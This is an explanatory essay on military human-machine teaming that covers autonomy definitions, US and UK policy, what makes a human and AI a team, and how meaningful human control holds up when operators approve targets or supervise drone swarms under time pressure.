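# Human-machine teaming in military AI: what it means and how to judge whether a team works and lasts

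## How militaries came to speak of human-machine teams

Human-machine teaming (HMT) is a military term for people and AI-enabled machines working interdependently toward a common goal. The machine might be a drone that flies alongside a pilot, or software that drafts plans for a staff officer. The word "team" implies that the machine is more than a tool, though people who use the term disagree about how much more. Whether a team is good depends on how well it performs, whether it lowers the risk of serious mistakes, and whether it can keep this up as people tire, units lose equipment and the software changes.

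Militaries added the term "human-machine team" to an older vocabulary for machines and the people who control them, and much of the confusion about teams starts there.

### Remote, automated, autonomous

"Remotely operated" describes where the operator is. The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a remotely operated platform as one that somebody actively controls without being physically on it. A typical example is a drone that a pilot steers through a video link.

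"Automated" and "autonomous" describe how a machine gets from its sensor readings to an action. *Human-Machine Teaming* (Joint Concept Note 1/18), a 2018 paper from the UK Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre, defines both terms. An automated system follows a predefined set of rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. An autonomous system can understand "higher-level intent and direction" and choose among several courses of action without depending on human oversight. Its overall activity will be predictable, but its individual actions may not be.

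Under that definition, a weapon that finds and attacks targets by itself without understanding anyone's intent would not be autonomous. The ministry conceded in an annex to the same note that there is no agreed boundary between automation and autonomy. Soldiers and engineers tend to call even a simple robot autonomous if it lasts a long time and needs little oversight, and a landmine can sometimes qualify. In legal and ethical debates, the word often means something with agency, which the ministry thought no machine would have for the foreseeable future. The ministry preferred to treat autonomy as a matter of degree that can differ between functions of one machine. The campaign group Article 36 welcomed this as a sign of flexibility in *Shifting definitions* (2018), and thought that pressure from civil society and members of Parliament had probably brought it about.

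A single drone can therefore be remotely operated when it fires and autonomous when it navigates. Greater autonomy also has a practical advantage, because remote control needs a radio link, which takes bandwidth and which an enemy can jam. The more a machine can do by itself, the less it needs that link.

### The loop and the American definition

Militaries also describe control by where a person stands in relation to the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. With a person in the loop, the machine attacks only what that person has selected or approved. With a person on the loop, the machine runs the cycle by itself while somebody watches and can stop it. With people out of the loop, nobody approves or supervises individual attacks.

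The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that this wording carried over from the 2012 version. The definition explicitly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so a weapon with a person on the loop is an autonomous weapon in American policy. The narrower phrase "fully autonomous weapon" is useful when no person approves or supervises individual attacks.

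The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model. The category includes "fire and forget" missiles, which home in on their target without further guidance from the operator. They count as semi-autonomous because a person picked the target, even if nobody can call the missile back.

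Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) roughly matches "in the loop" to the semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" to operator-supervised autonomous weapons. This match has led people to think that US policy requires a human in the loop. Before the 2023 revision, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the phrase had never appeared in Pentagon policy. The directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress, explained that a person can meet this requirement by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates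 autonomously. Its *Defense Primer* (2026) says that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, although many of them need senior officials' approval.

Britain and the United States can classify the same weapon differently. In the 2018 note, the ministry repeated that it did not operate lethal autonomous weapons and had no plans to develop them, but accepted that systems such as Phalanx were "very highly automated". Phalanx is a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles. In its automatic mode, it can detect and fire on them without a person choosing each one. Under the American definition, it appears to be an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

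The American definition may have changed by now. The 2023 text was still in force in June 2026, when President Donald Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered yearly reviews. A week later, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary with concerns about any revision that would shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. The deadline fell in early September, but it is not clear whether the Pentagon has issued an update.

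Decision-support systems, which propose targets, plans or assessments for a person to accept, change or reject, fit poorly into any of this. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so a program that suggests a target to an officer, who then sends an ordinary crewed aircraft, seems to fall outside it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published after the June memorandum, argues for closing that gap by treating the software that runs from detection to strike as a weapon system.

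### Where the idea came from

The idea comes partly from aviation, where "manned-unmanned teaming" was the usual name for a crewed aircraft and a drone working together. For instance, a helicopter crew might watch a drone's video and tell it where to look next. "Team" could mean little more than that the drone extended what the crew could see and reach.

A more ambitious version of the idea came from chess. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, and many observers thought humans were starting to lose their superiority in thinking. In 2005 a tournament allowed any combination of people and computers to enter. Two American amateurs won, although they were weaker players than the grandmasters they faced and had less computing power than other entrants.

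The pair ran three computers at once and were good at getting them to analyze the right positions deeply. Kasparov argued that "weak human + machine + better process" had beaten both a strong computer alone and a strong human with a machine but a worse process.

The UK Ministry of Defence opened its 2018 argument for teams with this story, and called chess an excellent example of human-computer collaboration. The story is weak evidence for a military policy because it describes only one tournament, and the same note lists game playing among the strengths of algorithms and understanding context among those of people. According to a footnote, DeepMind's program AlphaZero later learned to play chess at the highest level in four hours by playing itself, so the amateurs' advantage over a lone computer in 2005 may not hold against later programs. Kasparov's point about process carries over best.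 Other entrants had also combined people with machines, and the pair won because of how they worked with their computers.

The ministry went on to describe human-machine teams as humans, AI and robotics integrated into "warfighting systems" that exploit the capabilities of people and technologies to outperform opponents. It warned that automating whatever is easy to automate and leaving people to do the rest would produce forces that were cheap but less resilient and less effective. It wanted designers to start from what people and machines each do best, and to let operators vary how much control they exercise as the risk changes.

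The phrase spread, and in 2022 the British Army put "Generating Human-Machine Teams" on the cover of its approach to robotics. *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, a policy guide from the London defence think tank RUSI, presents such teams as a way to offset adversaries' advantages in a great power war. *Give us a hand, mate!*, a research review by Patel, Boardman and colleagues, repeats the ministry's 2018 sentence about the "core of future military advantage" almost word for word, but mentions only humans and AI, leaving out robots.

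### Why armed forces want teams

*What, Why and When?* (Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto, 2024), a Geneva Centre for Security Policy study for the Swiss defence department, gives three reasons for militaries' interest in human-machine teams.

The most visible change is that there are more robots on the battlefield. Recent wars have destroyed equipment quickly. Ukraine was reportedly losing over 10,000 drones a month, and Russia had lost over 2,000 tanks. Armies cannot easily buy many more tanks or fighter jets, so they look to large numbers of cheap machines they can afford to lose. They also want to send machines in place of soldiers where the fighting is most lethal.

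Armed forces also expect gains from autonomy. A drone that can act alone may survive where communications fail. Software can work through battlefield data faster than people can, which should make operations faster and more accurate. Autonomy should also relieve operators who would otherwise have too many machines to attend to, and let machines take over more kinds of dangerous jobs. Rickli and colleagues describe these expected gains as "perceived advantages".

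The remaining reason is that AI was still brittle. It could fail in surprising ways, and an enemy could fool it with false signals. Commanders have little incentive to field a weapon they cannot predict, so people stay involved. Rickli and colleagues also give an ethical reason, which is the continuing pressure to keep people involved in decisions to use deadly force.

The first two reasons explain why armed forces want more capable machines. Only brittleness and the ethical pressure explain why they want people working with those machines, and the brittleness described is that of AI in early 2024. The UK Ministry of Defence similarly limited the argument in its earlier note to narrow AI, meaning AI built for specific tasks, and wrote that its assumptions would no longer be valid once machines approached the full range of human abilities. A case for teams based on the machine's weaknesses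 therefore needs to be rechecked as machines improve, though the ethical case does not depend on reliability in the same way.

### The operator's team and the staff officer's team

The term "human-machine team" is used for two quite different arrangements. In one, an operator works with a physical machine. The usual example is the drone wingman, an uncrewed aircraft that flies with a crewed fighter, but there is clearer evidence of smaller drones in use. According to Just Security, Ukrainian operators in Operation Spiderweb in June 2025 selected the final targets on their screens, while the drones could adjust their flight path and continue to the target after losing the radio signal.

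The American company Anduril advertises its Altius drones as cheap autonomous systems that work in teams under one human operator, and has marketed them with that operator on the loop, according to Just Security. But in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, Anduril's chief executive said the operator still made the final decision on each target. The drones were technically capable of doing more than their users allowed. The US military is also reorganising around such machines. In September 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported the announcement of a command to bring military drone operations together. In December, Pentagon officials were still setting deadlines for firming it up, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

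How many machines one operator can handle depends heavily on the job. The 2018 note describes 2016 trials by the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the company Qinetiq, in which operators coped with four or five systems at once as long as none needed concentrated attention. Operators could keep watching four video feeds from circling drones, but flying one drone through difficult terrain under threat took all their attention, and they ignored the other systems, intentionally or not. Other trials found that one person could control 80 or more drones when the swarm appeared to the operator as a single unit.

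The other arrangement pairs a staff officer with planning or targeting software, and the team need not include an aircraft or weapon. The British doctrine centre had taken up this kind of team by 2024, when Walker and Smeddle (2024) asked in *Decision-making* how "human-machine teamed decision-makers" make decisions. By 2026 such software was in wartime use. Just Security describes AI in the Iran war as already automating or advising on steps before and after a weapon is aimed and fired. The best-known example in the United States is the Maven Smart System, which gathers surveillance data and possible targets on one screen. In February 2026 Defense One ran a photograph of a National Guard soldier at its interface, with a headline about Maven becoming the Pentagon's "everything app". *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026), also in Defense One, covers the US Air Force's plans for AI agents,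 which will need new doctrine, training and permissions before leaders and operators are comfortable with them.

In the staff officer's team, the officer's approval adds very little if the software filters the information so that only one option looks rational. The UK Ministry of Defence raised this problem in 2018 and called the result "the illusion of a human made decision". The team can still look like the safer of the two because a person normally makes the final decision.

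## What makes a human and a machine a team

The definition of a human-machine team determines whether a pilot with a drone wingman or a staff officer with planning software belongs to one. Some definitions are loose enough to include almost anyone who uses a modern weapon. Under the strictest definition, no armed force had a working human-machine team in early 2024.

### The loose definitions

The UK Ministry of Defence's 2018 description of human-machine teaming, the "effective integration" of humans, AI and robotics, is easy to meet. Rickli and colleagues applied it to a situation now common in war. An operator flies a drone, image recognition software picks out a possible target, and the operator drops a munition on it or passes its location to the artillery. This fits the description because a human, a robot and AI are working together well. Rickli and colleagues concluded that if every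 interaction with a machine counts as a team, the term is useless for analysis.

*How modern militaries are leveraging AI* (2023), from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, called for a still wider definition. It argued that people usually picture teaming as humans working with drones and other robots, although most interactions with AI involve software with no physical form. It urged the Pentagon to count these interactions as teaming too, including those with decision-support systems. The paper described a team as having four equally important elements: the humans, the machines, the interactions between them, and the interfaces they use. The machine must also have "a degree of agency to make determinations", which excludes a rifle or a radio but almost nothing that runs a trained model.

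Rickli and colleagues agree with the loose definitions that the machine in a team can be an algorithm, but disagree with them about what sort of relationship the human and the machine must have.

### The strict definitions

Strict definitions of a team start from research on human teams. Much of this literature borrows its wording from Salas and colleagues (1992), who described a team as two or more people who interact "dynamically, interdependently, and adaptively" toward a common and valued goal. Under this definition, each member has a specific role, and membership lasts for a limited time.

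Brill and colleagues (2018), as Rickli and colleagues quote them, applied this to machines. In their account, teammates do complementary jobs with little overlap. They have "bounded autonomy", meaning they act on their own judgment within limits set by the organisation and the situation. They share knowledge, learn, and come to trust one another. They also act with benevolence, helping each other and the team.

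In *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023) collected research published since 2021, mapped which papers cited which, and read the best-connected ones. None of those papers tried to distinguish teaming from related terms such as "collaboration", though the researchers had expected the most central papers to share a common idea of what teaming is. Most of the literature used words like "partner" and "teammate" as buzzwords.

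Berretta and colleagues wrote their own definition, drawing on research about human teams and on elements from the papers. It describes one or more people and one or more AI systems that are at least partly autonomous, acting as team members with "unique and complementary capabilities". They work interdependently toward a common goal and adapt their roles as they go, which requires coordination and communication in both directions. The definition also requires trust, along with shared intents, situational awareness and mental models. Rickli and colleagues adopted it for military teams.

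This definition confuses what makes something a team with what makes a team good. A platoon whose members distrust each other is still a team, though a bad one. If trust is part of the definition, an assessor who finds that a crew distrusts its drone would have to conclude that there is no team to assess. It seems better to define a team by interdependence and a common goal, and to treat most of the other conditions as things a team can have more or less of.

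### Taking the conditions apart

Interdependence means that each member's results depend on what the others do. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, borrowed a scale of interdependence from the psychology of human teams and applied it to 54 experiments on human-AI teams. In "pooled" work, members contribute separately without interacting. In "sequential" work, one member must finish before the next can start. "Reciprocal" work goes back and forth between two members, and in "intensive" work everyone interacts at once. None of the experiments involved pooled work, and they divided fairly evenly among the other three kinds.

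The scale shows how widely the meaning of "team" varies. In one experiment described as human-AI teaming, software compared a face with a record and recommended whether to let the person into a building, and a human decided. In another, an AI navigator supplied waypoints to a human pilot while a human photographer took reconnaissance pictures, and none of them could complete the mission alone. The largest group in the sample, with 18 studies, resembled the face-checking experiment in that one AI advised one person, who made the final decision and could technically have done the job without it.

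A shared goal is harder to define when one team member is a machine. *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* (2025), a research review, calls shared goals essential to any team. But Hughes and Habli ask what it means to share a goal with an AI, and whether that goal should be the task's or the whole team's. The difference matters in war. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, describes a targeting system that reliably finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons into them but does not account for nearby civilians. This system shares the operator's immediate goal of hitting the vehicle, but not the goal of the mission, which includes holding fire when an attack would kill too many civilians.

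The most demanding condition for the machine in the strict definitions is that roles can change. Berretta and colleagues want an AI that can support a person, take over from them, cooperate with them or set limits on them as the situation requires. Experiments rarely include such changes. Of the 54 studies that Hughes and Habli coded, 42 gave the human and the AI jobs that they could not have swapped. The AI advised others in 32 studies and managed others in two. There is also some tension within the strict definition, because the more unique each member's capabilities are, the less they can exchange roles. The condition makes most sense for tasks that both can do, such as navigating or keeping watch.

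Communication has to run both ways. A program that draws boxes around vehicles on a screen gives its operator information, but the operator cannot ask why it drew a box or tell it that the unit is now looking for ambulances to protect. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published a report on military teams called *Human-AI Teaming* (2022). It says that NASA researchers listed two-way communication about the mission's goals and rationale as one of three basic principles for human-machine teams. Rickli and colleagues point out that in combat, jamming will interrupt the link, and frightened or overloaded soldiers give unclear orders.

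A shared mental model is a common understanding of the work that lets team members anticipate one another. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) divides it into a task model, which covers goals and processes, and a team model, which covers who does what and what to expect of them. A machine can have a good task model and almost no team model. For example, it may represent the route in detail but not that the sergeant has been awake for thirty hours and will probably miss a text alert. The strict definition adds shared awareness of the situation, but an expert interviewed by Rickli and colleagues preferred "distributed" awareness, in which different members hold different parts of the picture. That seems more realistic when one member is a machine that processes thousands of images an hour.

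Finally, trust depends partly on the people, so the same drone could meet this condition with one crew and fail it with another. Wood uses the psychologists Malle and Ullman's distinction between performance trust, which concerns whether something is capable and reliable, and moral trust, which concerns whether it is sincere and ethical. Most people who say they trust a machine mean that they trust its performance. Brill's condition of benevolence concerns moral trust, and it is unclear what a machine would have to do to meet it. In practice, a team needs calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches the machine's reliability in the given situation.

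### Four cases

The drone operator with image recognition meets both loose definitions of a team but fails most of the strict one. The same is largely true of Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for using AI to analyse surveillance footage. The Atlantic Council used Maven as an example of teaming with software. Rickli and colleagues argued that the software, which detected, sorted and flagged objects, was not a teammate because it took no part in deciding who should do what. Their judgment applies to the earlier version of Maven, which has since grown into the larger Maven Smart System.

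A drone wingman comes closer to being a teammate. In the usual concept, a pilot directs a few drones that fly ahead to scout, jam, strike or draw fire. The pilot depends on them for protection, and they depend on the pilot for their tasks. In October 2023 an onboard AI system flew the Kratos XQ-58A Valkyrie alongside crewed aircraft for the first time. Rickli and colleagues thought the concept would involve real interdependence and two-way communication, but that the technology of the time could not support everything a teammate does socially.

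The remaining, newer case is the language-model agent, a program built on the technology behind chatbots that carries out a task over many steps by itself. Suppose a staff officer asks one to plan a river crossing for a brigade. The agent requests a list of the bridges the engineers have inspected, drafts several courses of action and checks them against fuel and timing. It then reports that the fastest plan relies on week-old imagery. The officer rejects that plan and has the agent check the next one for weaknesses.

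The table shows how all four measure up against the strict conditions. The wingman entries describe the concept more than any aircraft in service, and the agent entries describe what a good agent can do on a task like the river crossing.

| Condition | Drone operator with image recognition | Project Maven (as of early 2024) | Drone wingman | Language-model agent (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interdependence | Weak, since the operator can also search by eye | Mostly one-way, since analysts work from its flags | Yes | Yes, on a long task |
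| Common goal | For the task only | For the task only | For the mission, as the pilot sets it | For the mission, as the officer states it |
| Changing roles | No | No | Partly, when the pilot reassigns it | Partly, mostly when the officer asks |
| Two-way communication | No | No | Yes, while the link holds | Yes |
| Shared mental model | No | No | Limited | Good for the task, weaker for the team |
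| Trust | Possible on the human side | Possible on the human side | Possible on the human side | Possible on the human side |

The staff officer's software fits the description of a teammate at least as well as the aircraft does, and it communicates better. This would have surprised many people in 2018, when a robot seemed the obvious candidate for a machine teammate.

### From tool to teammate

Rickli and colleagues preferred to place human-machine relationships on a continuum from tool through collaborator to teammate. They put a remotely piloted surveillance drone at the tool end, Maven somewhere between tool and collaborator, and the wingman further along. They reserved the teammate end for "future capabilities". As a relationship moves toward that end, it becomes more complex, going from one-way commands to fluid cooperation, and the technology has to mature enough to support it. They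 expected autonomy to increase as well.

The agent in the river crossing suggests that a machine can collaborate well without having much autonomy. It communicates about as well as the relationship requires, but the officer can make it get approval for every action. Chen and colleagues allow for this when they compare terms. They give human-machine teaming a high level of collaboration but only low to medium autonomy, and reserve "human-autonomy teaming" for cases where both are high. It is probably more useful to rate a machine's collaboration and autonomy separately than to combine them on one scale.

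In February 2024, Rickli and colleagues concluded that real, operational human-machine teams did not yet exist. They said this was because machines were worse than humans at critical thinking and problem solving, and lacked social intelligence and a "theory of mind", the ability to take account of what another person believes and intends. They thought closing the gap would take fundamental advances in AI and cognitive science, and perhaps even synthetic biology.

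Seeber and colleagues (2020), quoted by Rickli and colleagues, wanted a machine teammate to take part in at least some of the steps of solving a complex problem: defining the problem, finding its causes, proposing and evaluating solutions, choosing one, planning, acting, learning from past interactions, and joining the review afterwards. In 2023 the Atlantic Council cited a Marine Corps school that used language models in war games. The models supplied and connected information, while human planners refined the courses of action. Agents in 2026 can do nearly all of these steps themselves, which is well beyond "at least some" and makes much of the list out of date.

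Learning from past interactions is the weakest item. An agent can keep notes about an officer's preferences and reread them, but working with that officer does not usually change the underlying model. Theory of mind is harder to judge. In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, called AI's inability to model human partners the biggest obstacle to teaming. Language models can now often infer the false beliefs of a colleague who missed a briefing, but tracking the states of mind of several exhausted people through a night of fighting is much harder.

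Rickli and colleagues also wanted "graceful handoff", in which the machine passes a task back to a person when it reaches its limits. That requires the machine to detect its limits, but language models still sometimes give a confident answer when they should report that they can't answer. The person must also be alert enough to take over.

The 2024 verdict is therefore mostly wrong now about machines, but it could still be right about teams in military service, because better agents do not by themselves show that any unit has learned to work with them as a team. The research is also behind the technology. Hughes and Habli's sample stops at April 2025. Games were the most common setting, and only seven of the papers concern aviation, the military or space.

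### Whether "teammate" is the wrong word

Some researchers would not call a machine a teammate, however capable it becomes. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2021), whose argument the National Academies set out, warned that designers cannot deliver the perfect teammate the word implies, so users will end up "misled, deceived, and disappointed". He preferred terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances" because they make clear that the machine serves human goals and people stay in control.

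Two more specific complaints underlie this. One is that a soldier in a team wants the mission to succeed and can be punished for a reckless act, while a machine pursues whatever objective people gave it and cannot be punished. *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* lists accountability among the differences between human-AI teams and human ones. If officers describe a targeting program as a member of the team, it becomes easier to blame "the team" for a bad strike.

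The other complaint is that the word may lead people to trust a machine more than its performance justifies. Berretta and colleagues, who support the term, cite research in which people accept an AI more readily, and feel better about working with it, when they see it as a teammate. They count this as a benefit. But an operator who likes a machine more because it is called a teammate has learned nothing about how often it is wrong. That may do little harm in an office, while with a weapon it could lead someone to approve a target without checking it. The research concerns acceptance, however, and people can accept a machine without relying on it blindly.

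The National Academies committee considered Shneiderman's argument and kept the teammate metaphor. It conceded that the AI systems of 2022 fell well short of being effective teammates, but denied that calling something a teammate implies that it equals a person in abilities, responsibility or authority. Armed forces have long worked with animals, so not every member of a military team has to be human. People, search dogs and drones had interdependent roles in the response to the 2021 apartment building collapse in Surfside, Florida, and the dogs did not need to search the way a person would.

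The committee considers a human and a machine a team when they are interdependent and the machine has some autonomy. A soldier relies on a helmet and a map, but these are not team members because they have no interdependent capabilities and no shared understanding of the task. Once a machine has an interdependent role, methods developed for teams become useful because people need to know what the machine will do next, divide the work with it, and back it up and be backed up by it. Johnson and Vera (2019), whom the committee cites, use "team intelligence" to mean the knowledge, skills and strategies for managing interdependence. The committee added that the need for coordination grows as machines become more capable, so this argument has become stronger as machines have improved since 2022.

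The committee's reply defends team methods well, but is less convincing about the word "team". An air force could train pilots and wingman drones together, and study how they coordinate, while still calling the drones equipment in its manuals. The reply also works partly because the committee requires less than Brill or Berretta did, leaving out benevolence and any suggestion that the machine cares about the goal.

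On accountability, the committee said that humans should be in charge because they are legally and morally responsible. To build that responsibility into the vocabulary, Wood proposes that people who work with opaque autonomous systems think of themselves as "handlers", as people who work with dogs do. A handler depends on the dog's abilities and cannot fully predict it, but still answers for what it does. Wood admits that the analogy is imperfect and treats it as a starting point. Wood hopes that people will eventually regard these systems as collaborators, so even this proposal comes fairly close to the language that Shneiderman wanted to avoid.

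### What each definition makes an assessor measure

The definition of a team determines what counts as evidence that it works. Under the British wording, the test is whether the combined force beats its opponents. The UK Ministry of Defence argued that quality should become an attribute of the whole force instead of the individual platform, and that a well-designed force would act quickly and adapt to changing circumstances. An assessor would therefore run exercises against a thinking enemy and change the conditions partway through. Such an exercise could show that one force is better than another without showing whether the human-machine relationship contributed to the difference.

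If the interface matters as much as the machine, as the Atlantic Council's four elements suggest, then testing the algorithm's accuracy covers only part of the team. The assessor also has to test whether operators can read the display under pressure and know how to use what it shows.

If interdependence is the core of the definition, assessors have to test the people and the machine together. The National Academies committee wrote that a team's performance cannot be broken down into individual performances, so separate scores for the officer and the software would not add up to a team score. An assessor could first use Hughes and Habli's scale to record whether the work is sequential, reciprocal or intensive, then delay or corrupt one member's contribution and see how the others' contributions change. Results from a sequential team, such as one in which a person accepts or rejects a machine's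 recommendation, may not apply to a pilot with four wingmen.

The strict definition of a team has the most requirements and is supported by the least measurement. An assessor needs to find out whether roles change in practice, whether the human and the machine each act differently in response to the other's messages, and whether trust rises and falls with reliability. Berretta and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have largely neglected how to measure the qualities of a good human-AI team. They report that an earlier review by O'Neill and colleagues found 70 studies on performance, 24 on trust, 15 on team coordination and only six on shared mental models. In *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 104 experiments published up to 2025 and also found that researchers examined performance most often, then trust, and team processes less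 often than either.

An assessor can measure shared mental models by stopping an exercise without warning, asking each member what the others are about to do, and comparing the answers with what they do when it resumes. The assessor can't question the image recognition software on a drone this way. A language-model agent can answer in plain English, though the assessor would still have to check that the agent's behaviour matches its answer.

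## Where a team ends and an autonomous weapon begins

In American policy, a weapon with a person on the loop still counts as autonomous. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a report for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes software that finds a target and leaves the decision to a person as "not autonomous per se". But if that person has only a few seconds to decide, the strike will probably go ahead much as it would have without them.

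So in practice, a person must be able to understand the attack and change its outcome, not just be present.

### Control and teaming

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people keep enough understanding, time and power to decide on a use of force and answer for it. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase. The International Committee of the Red Cross still called for such control in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), although by then, according to a United Nations transcript, delegates had discussed a text that used "control and human judgment" instead.

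Nobody has settled what the requirement demands. According to Heller's *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), most proposals follow the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group critical of such weapons. ICRAC wants a person to have full awareness of the target area, enough time to deliberate about the target, and a way to abort the attack quickly. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader list, drawn from earlier reviews, that also includes the operator's training, the weapon's tested reliability, and a system for holding people accountable.

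ICRAC's conditions apply while the attack is happening. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) allows control to come earlier. In their account, people must make all the moral decisions, but a machine may carry out one they have already made. A guided torpedo does this when it hits the ship its operators chose. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises a certain type of ship by its sound is less clear, because nobody chose that particular ship. An uncrewed vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat is further still from a human decision. Van Diggelen and colleagues say they cannot draw an exact boundary along this spectrum.

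A weapon can be under human control without being part of a team, because control is a standard for who determines the use of force and teaming is a way of dividing work. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), M.L. Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, describes attacks on fixed, well-mapped buildings. Analysts spend days or weeks on the plan, lawyers advise, and a senior official approves the target. A Tomahawk missile can then fly more than 1,000 miles to hit it. People have determined the use of force and can answer for it, but the missile isn't part of a team. This is control in van Diggelen's sense, but it would fail ICRAC's conditions if nobody could abort the attack.

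A team can also work well without human control over the use of force. Suppose the uncrewed vessel works with a crewed frigate. They share radar data, swap search areas and cover each other's blind spots, so they are interdependent and have a common goal. But if the vessel alone judges what counts as a threat and fires before the crew can react, the crew does not control that use of force.

Van Diggelen and colleagues want to use teaming to achieve human control, and they describe reusable patterns for dividing tasks. In one, a surveillance drone flies by itself until the operator notices civilians and takes over. They say that such patterns support control but cannot guarantee it, because the operator has to be alert and well informed when it is time to take over. Otherwise the operator is blamed for a badly designed system.

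### Three means of control

Puscas sets out three practical means of control, taken from a 2020 report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the Red Cross. People can control the weapon's parameters, such as the types of target it may attack. They can control the environment of use, for instance by restricting the weapon to a certain area. They can also control the weapon through human-machine interaction, by supervising it during use and stepping in.

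Strict limits on where a weapon is used, and against what, can make up for a crew's limited ability to intervene. The Goalkeeper, a ship's gun that can fire on incoming missiles by itself, leaves its crew very little time to step in. According to van Diggelen and colleagues, navies use its autonomous mode only in open water and against fast missiles, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris is less likely to hurt anyone. These limits also mean there is little else nearby for the gun to hit.

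### Approving targets in seconds

Suppose targeting software sends an officer 60 proposals an hour, and checking one properly takes three minutes. The officer has to look at the imagery, see how old it is, find out who else is nearby and consider whether the attack is worth the harm it could do. The officer can therefore check only 20 proposals an hour. The other 40 have to wait, or the officer has to reject or approve them without a proper check. If the officer divided the hour evenly, each proposal would get one minute. Keeping up would take three officers working without a break.

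The three minutes are an assumption, but the pace is plausible. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (Schwarz and Renic, 2025) quotes a press report that people using the Pentagon's Project Maven could sign off on as many as 80 targets in an hour, an average of 45 seconds each. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) quotes a source on Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as targets. The source reported normally spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure that the target was male.

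These figures do not show how thoroughly others had checked the targets beforehand, and a few seconds may be enough for a final look at a target that analysts have studied for a week. But if the 20 seconds are the only human examination, the software has in effect chosen the target. Bo points out that militaries could also convert such systems to attack without approval. For the 40 proposals that our officer cannot examine, this would remove the delay and change almost nothing else.

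The most direct remedy is to control the interaction by limiting the queue to 20 proposals an hour, but the military then loses much of the speed it bought the software for. It could instead restrict the parameters and the environment, so that the software proposes only tanks on open ground far from any village. If a check then took one minute, the officer could examine all 60 proposals. Checking a random sample of 20 would help estimate how often the software is wrong, but it would not give the officer control over the other 40 attacks.

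### One operator and many drones

Now suppose one operator supervises 20 armed drones searching a valley. When a drone finds a target, it alerts the operator and attacks ten seconds later unless the operator forbids it. If three drones send alerts at once, the operator has about three seconds for each. The operator can abort an attack, as ICRAC requires, but lacks the awareness and time that ICRAC also requires.

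According to Heller, an operator who watches everything constantly gets overloaded, while one who relaxes until an alert arrives must switch suddenly from easy work to hard work, which is when people are very likely to make errors. Presenting the drones as a single swarm, as in the British trials, helps the operator tell them where to go but does not help with judging each possible target.

What happens when the operator does nothing matters a great deal. Drones that need permission to attack will miss some targets while the operator is busy, whereas drones that attack unless the operator vetoes it will attack some targets that nobody has checked. Requiring permission is safer for civilians, but with enough drones the operator will face the same queue as the targeting officer did.

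Limits on what the drones may attack, where, and for how long can make the operator's job more manageable. A commander might allow them to attack only armoured vehicles, only in a valley that civilians have left, and only for the next half hour. The operator would then mostly need to watch for signs that these conditions no longer hold, such as a column of refugees entering the valley. One person may be able to do that for 20 drones, though probably not if they are spread over several valleys.

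There is a little evidence that soldiers would prefer this. Van Diggelen and colleagues had eight soldiers work with simulated, unarmed robots in virtual reality. Some thought control was important but didn't want to have to approve many of the robots' activities. Participants also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. The researchers suggested that more control in advance could reduce the need for communication.

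### A wingman that loses its link

A drone wingman is on its way to attack when jamming cuts its radio link to the pilot, and the drone continues the attack. Whether this is autonomous targeting depends on what the pilot decided before the link failed.

If the pilot had selected a particular missile launcher, the wingman is carrying out the pilot's decision, much as a fire-and-forget missile would. In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Heller cites a Ukrainian quadcopter that flew itself after locking on to its target. If the pilot had only told the wingman to destroy any launchers in the area, the wingman is now selecting targets unsupervised. It would then be a fully autonomous weapon while the link is down, even though it was part of a supervised team a minute earlier.

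Even when the pilot chose the target, the decision becomes less reliable with time. Van Diggelen and colleagues explain that deciding in advance leaves more time to think but means knowing less about the situation when the weapon strikes. An ambulance could stop next to the launcher after the link fails. The pilot would call off the attack but can no longer see the ambulance or reach the wingman.

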